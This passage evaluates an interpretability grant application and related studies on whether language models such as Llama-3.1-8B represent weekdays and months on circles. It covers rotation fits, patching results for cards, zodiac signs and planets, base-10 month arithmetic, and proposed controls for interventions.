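The final step works because the successors of the first $n-1$ members include every member except $s(n)$. Applying the map $k$ times moves every member $k$ places, so correct answers for every duration add nothing beyond correct answers for a single step.

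In a simplex, the map that shifts each member by one place is an exact rotation when there are seven members. For the twelve months it also includes a reflection, because the shift flips the sign of the pattern that alternates between odd and even months. A pure rotation can still match the map in ten of the eleven dimensions, so it fits nearly as well.

The fitted rotation also depends on donor data. The fit uses activations from every day of the week, so the rotation can return something close to the target's own centroid. Applying it is then much like patching in an average donor. This may be why it did slightly better than real donors for months, since an average is less noisy than a single activation.

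The applicant's control was a "fractional-power" rotation, which turns the activation by the wrong amount. Accuracy fell to 8–14%, about chance for twelve months and seven days. But accuracy would drop with any ordering of the days or months, because this rotation puts the activation between centroids, where no particular day or month is the right answer.

The missing control is to fit a rotation to the days in a shuffled order, such as alphabetical (Friday, Monday, Saturday, Sunday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday), and check whether it sends Friday to Monday and Monday to Saturday. If it works as well as the calendar rotation, the calendar rotation's success is not evidence of anything specific to calendar order.

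It probably would work. Even in the invented cyclic week, where the real order is built into the distances, a rotation can nearly reproduce a shuffled one. Averaged over all orders, the best rotation brings each day to a point whose cosine with its target is at least

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k \sqrt{\lambda_k}\right)^2}{(n-1)\sum_k \lambda_k} \approx 0.91,$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the six eigenvalues after centring. This leaves a typical error of at most 0.34, while every other day is at least 1.00 from the target. The nearest day would therefore usually be the intended one, whatever the order.

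A rotation in six dimensions has too much freedom to test the order of seven days. The experiment would be more informative if it used two or three dimensions and set the rest to their average. Researchers could instead leave some days out of the fit, provided they also exclude those days from the average used for centring, which would otherwise leak information about them.

### Cards, zodiac signs and planets

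The applicant had found that other closed sets separated much as days and months did, so they ran the causal test on some of them. The application gives two accuracies for each category but doesn't specify what each one measures. They might be for the donor patch and the fitted rotation, or for the two models.

The percentages show how small the samples were. They match the following counts, assuming both figures in a pair come from the same items.

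| Category | Reported accuracies | Matching counts | Reported $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing cards | 82%, 73% | 9 and 8 of 11 | below 0.000001 |
| Zodiac signs | 42%, 33% | 5 and 4 of 12 | below 0.02 |
| Planets | 33%, 17% | 2 and 1 of 6 | 0.17 |

The application confirms that six planets were testable. If chance is one in eight, two successes out of six give $p = 0.17$, so this p-value probably corresponds to the higher figure.

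The result for planets is inconclusive because the test has only six items. Three successes would be needed to reach the usual 5% threshold. If the true success rate were 42%, the higher figure for zodiac signs, the test would reach that threshold only about half the time.

Longer names may explain the lower scores. The applicant patched only the last piece of a name such as "Sagittarius", so later layers could still read the earlier pieces, which belong to the original name. The applicant calls this leakage and reports that accuracy fell as the average name got longer. But this comparison has only three to five data points, and three categories would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

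The applicant proposes patching every token of the name and requests funding for this test. If accuracy rose to the level of the cards, leakage would be a good explanation for the gap. But two names may have different numbers of tokens, so their positions don't line up. The researcher could use only pairs of equal length, or choose categories whose names are all single tokens.

A perfect score for planets or cards would show that the patched activation identifies the planet or card, but it would give little evidence of how the model represents the order.

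### Adding months in base 10

To find out whether a model rotates around the circle, researchers have to look at the layer where it combines the day or month with the duration. Feucht and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B in a paper listed by ICML. They found that for "six months after August", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

They first located the calculation using distributed alignment search, which searches for a small set of directions in which patching changes one chosen quantity, such as the starting day. At the last token of weekday questions, just before the MLP in layer 18, they found eight directions that carried the starting day and eight that carried the duration. Patching in these directions changed the answer as predicted in more than 98% of test pairs. Just after that MLP, patching the answer worked about as well, while patching the inputs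 was much less effective than before. The same change happened in the same place for months, hours and ordinary sums.

The model can use a circle in this step only if one is present. Circular probes found the ring at the day's own token throughout the network, but at the last token they found no reliable ring of answers until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already computed the answer. This is weaker evidence than the patching, because the probes covered only the top five principal components and would have missed a ring in other directions.

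The strongest evidence comes from patching between different kinds of question. When Feucht and colleagues moved the layer 18 answer from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without any intervention. In the other direction, they patched from month questions into ordinary sums, and the model produced the undivided total, such as 14, in over 60% of cases. (This includes cases in which it gave the total plus 100, an oddity they can only partly explain.)

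This is hard to reconcile with a calculation on a ring of twelve. On such a ring, 3 and 15 are the same point (March), but in the patched sums they led to different numbers. Even when the model gave a wrong answer to a question like "twenty months after October", patching revealed the correct total 63% of the time. The search for directions doesn't explain this success either, since Feucht and colleagues had fitted the directions separately for each task.

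The model does use circles for the addition, but these circles represent numbers, and none has a period of 7 or 12. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, explains the idea with 6 + 8. On a circle with period 2, both numbers and their sum are at 0. On a circle with period 5, the numbers are at 1 and 3 and the sum is at 4. On a circle with period 10, they are at 6 and 8 and the sum is again at 4. Together with the positions on larger circles of period 20, 50 and 100, these identify the sum as 14.

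To test whether these circles affect the model's answers, the researchers trained probes on ordinary sums to read the position on each circle. They then used the probes to change the total in questions about days, months and hours. On average the answers followed the new total, although the answers to some individual questions did not. The researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, so Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

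They also identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP, that write strongly to the directions carrying the answer to a sum. The table shows accuracy when they set these neurons to zero, and when they instead set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero.

| Task (durations up to one cycle) | No change | 28 neurons off | All others off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
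| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

Switching off thousands of other neurons is a demanding control, and it harmed performance far less than switching off the 28. However, accuracy without the 28 neurons is still well above chance, so the model must have other ways to get the answer.

Feucht and colleagues also cite the model's errors. The model was always right about months when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% right when the answer went past December. On a ring, passing December should be no harder than passing June. Longer durations explain part of the gap, but accuracy past December is still only about 67% for durations of up to twelve months. The wording seems to matter too. Haim and McNamee measured 95% accuracy for the same model when they used Engels and colleagues' prompt and allowed only month names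 as answers. The errors are therefore weaker evidence about the method of calculation than the patches.

The results for weekdays are less consistent. To predict the results of patching between weekdays and sums, Feucht and colleagues had to count Monday as 5. Steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They also didn't study how it turns 14 back into February, so the model could still use the ring in that step.

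An unreviewed replication by Yudin (2026), in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, supports the steering result. Steering produced the intended day 55% of the time and the intended month 65% of the time. But removing all twelve probe directions at layer 18 barely reduced weekday accuracy, from 69% to 67%. Yudin attributes this to the model keeping several copies of the same information. With freshly trained probes, however, removing twelve directions at layer 18 alone reduced accuracy to about 25%, while removing such directions from eight layers at once reduced it to 29%. Yudin doesn't reconcile these results, so the number of copies is uncertain.

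These results are consistent with what Engels and colleagues observed. They changed the ring at the day's own token, before the addition. If a later layer reads the day from the ring and converts it to a number, changing the ring changes the answer, even though the model never adds by rotating around it. The newer work does call into question their claim that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, but only for one model. Nobody has run the same tests on Mistral 7B, where the clustered plane worked.

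### Better controls for interventions

An intervention on the ring can succeed because it conveys which day is meant, because it is large, or because the fitting procedure can fit any order. Each possibility needs its own control. The table applies these controls to the prompt "Two days from Monday is".

| Control | What the researcher does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same member | Patches in "Monday" from another sentence | Whether patching itself disturbs the answer |
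| Wrong member | Patches in each of the other six days in turn | Whether every donor gives its own answer and no other |
| Other category | Patches in "March", or uses the same plane in an unrelated task | Whether the effect is specific to days |
| Matched norm | Adds a different vector of the same length | Whether the size of the change is enough |
| Shuffled order | Fits the plane or rotation to the days in another order | Whether calendar order matters |

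Patching in "March" could be especially informative for testing whether the activation encodes the month itself or the third place in a list. The model would output "May" in the first case and "Friday" in the second, treating third place as Wednesday.

The unrelated task is useful because a strong intervention may damage everything the model does. Yudin used questions about the capitals of countries, and removing the counting directions didn't affect the model's performance on them.

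An intervention's size can cause it to fail as well as succeed. When Yudin steered at five layers at once instead of one, the success rate for weekdays fell from 44% to 6%, probably because the activations had moved too far from anything the model normally produces. Gupta and colleagues matched the length of every comparison vector in their experiment on the predicted hour, so size can't explain their results.

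A random vector of the right length is still an easy control to beat. The differences between seven days occupy only six of 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector typically has about 4% of its length in those six, and most of the change it makes is unrelated to the days. A fairer control would be a random vector within the six dimensions, which changes the day code by the same amount but not toward any particular day.

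For the shuffled order, two of the 360 cyclic orders need separate treatment because they count every second day and every third day. On a true ring, the steps in these orders are also exact rotations, so they should work as well as the calendar order. The calendar should therefore be compared with the other 357. If the plane fitted to the calendar order changes the model's answers much more reliably than planes fitted to those 357, the calendar arrangement contributes something beyond the identity of each day.
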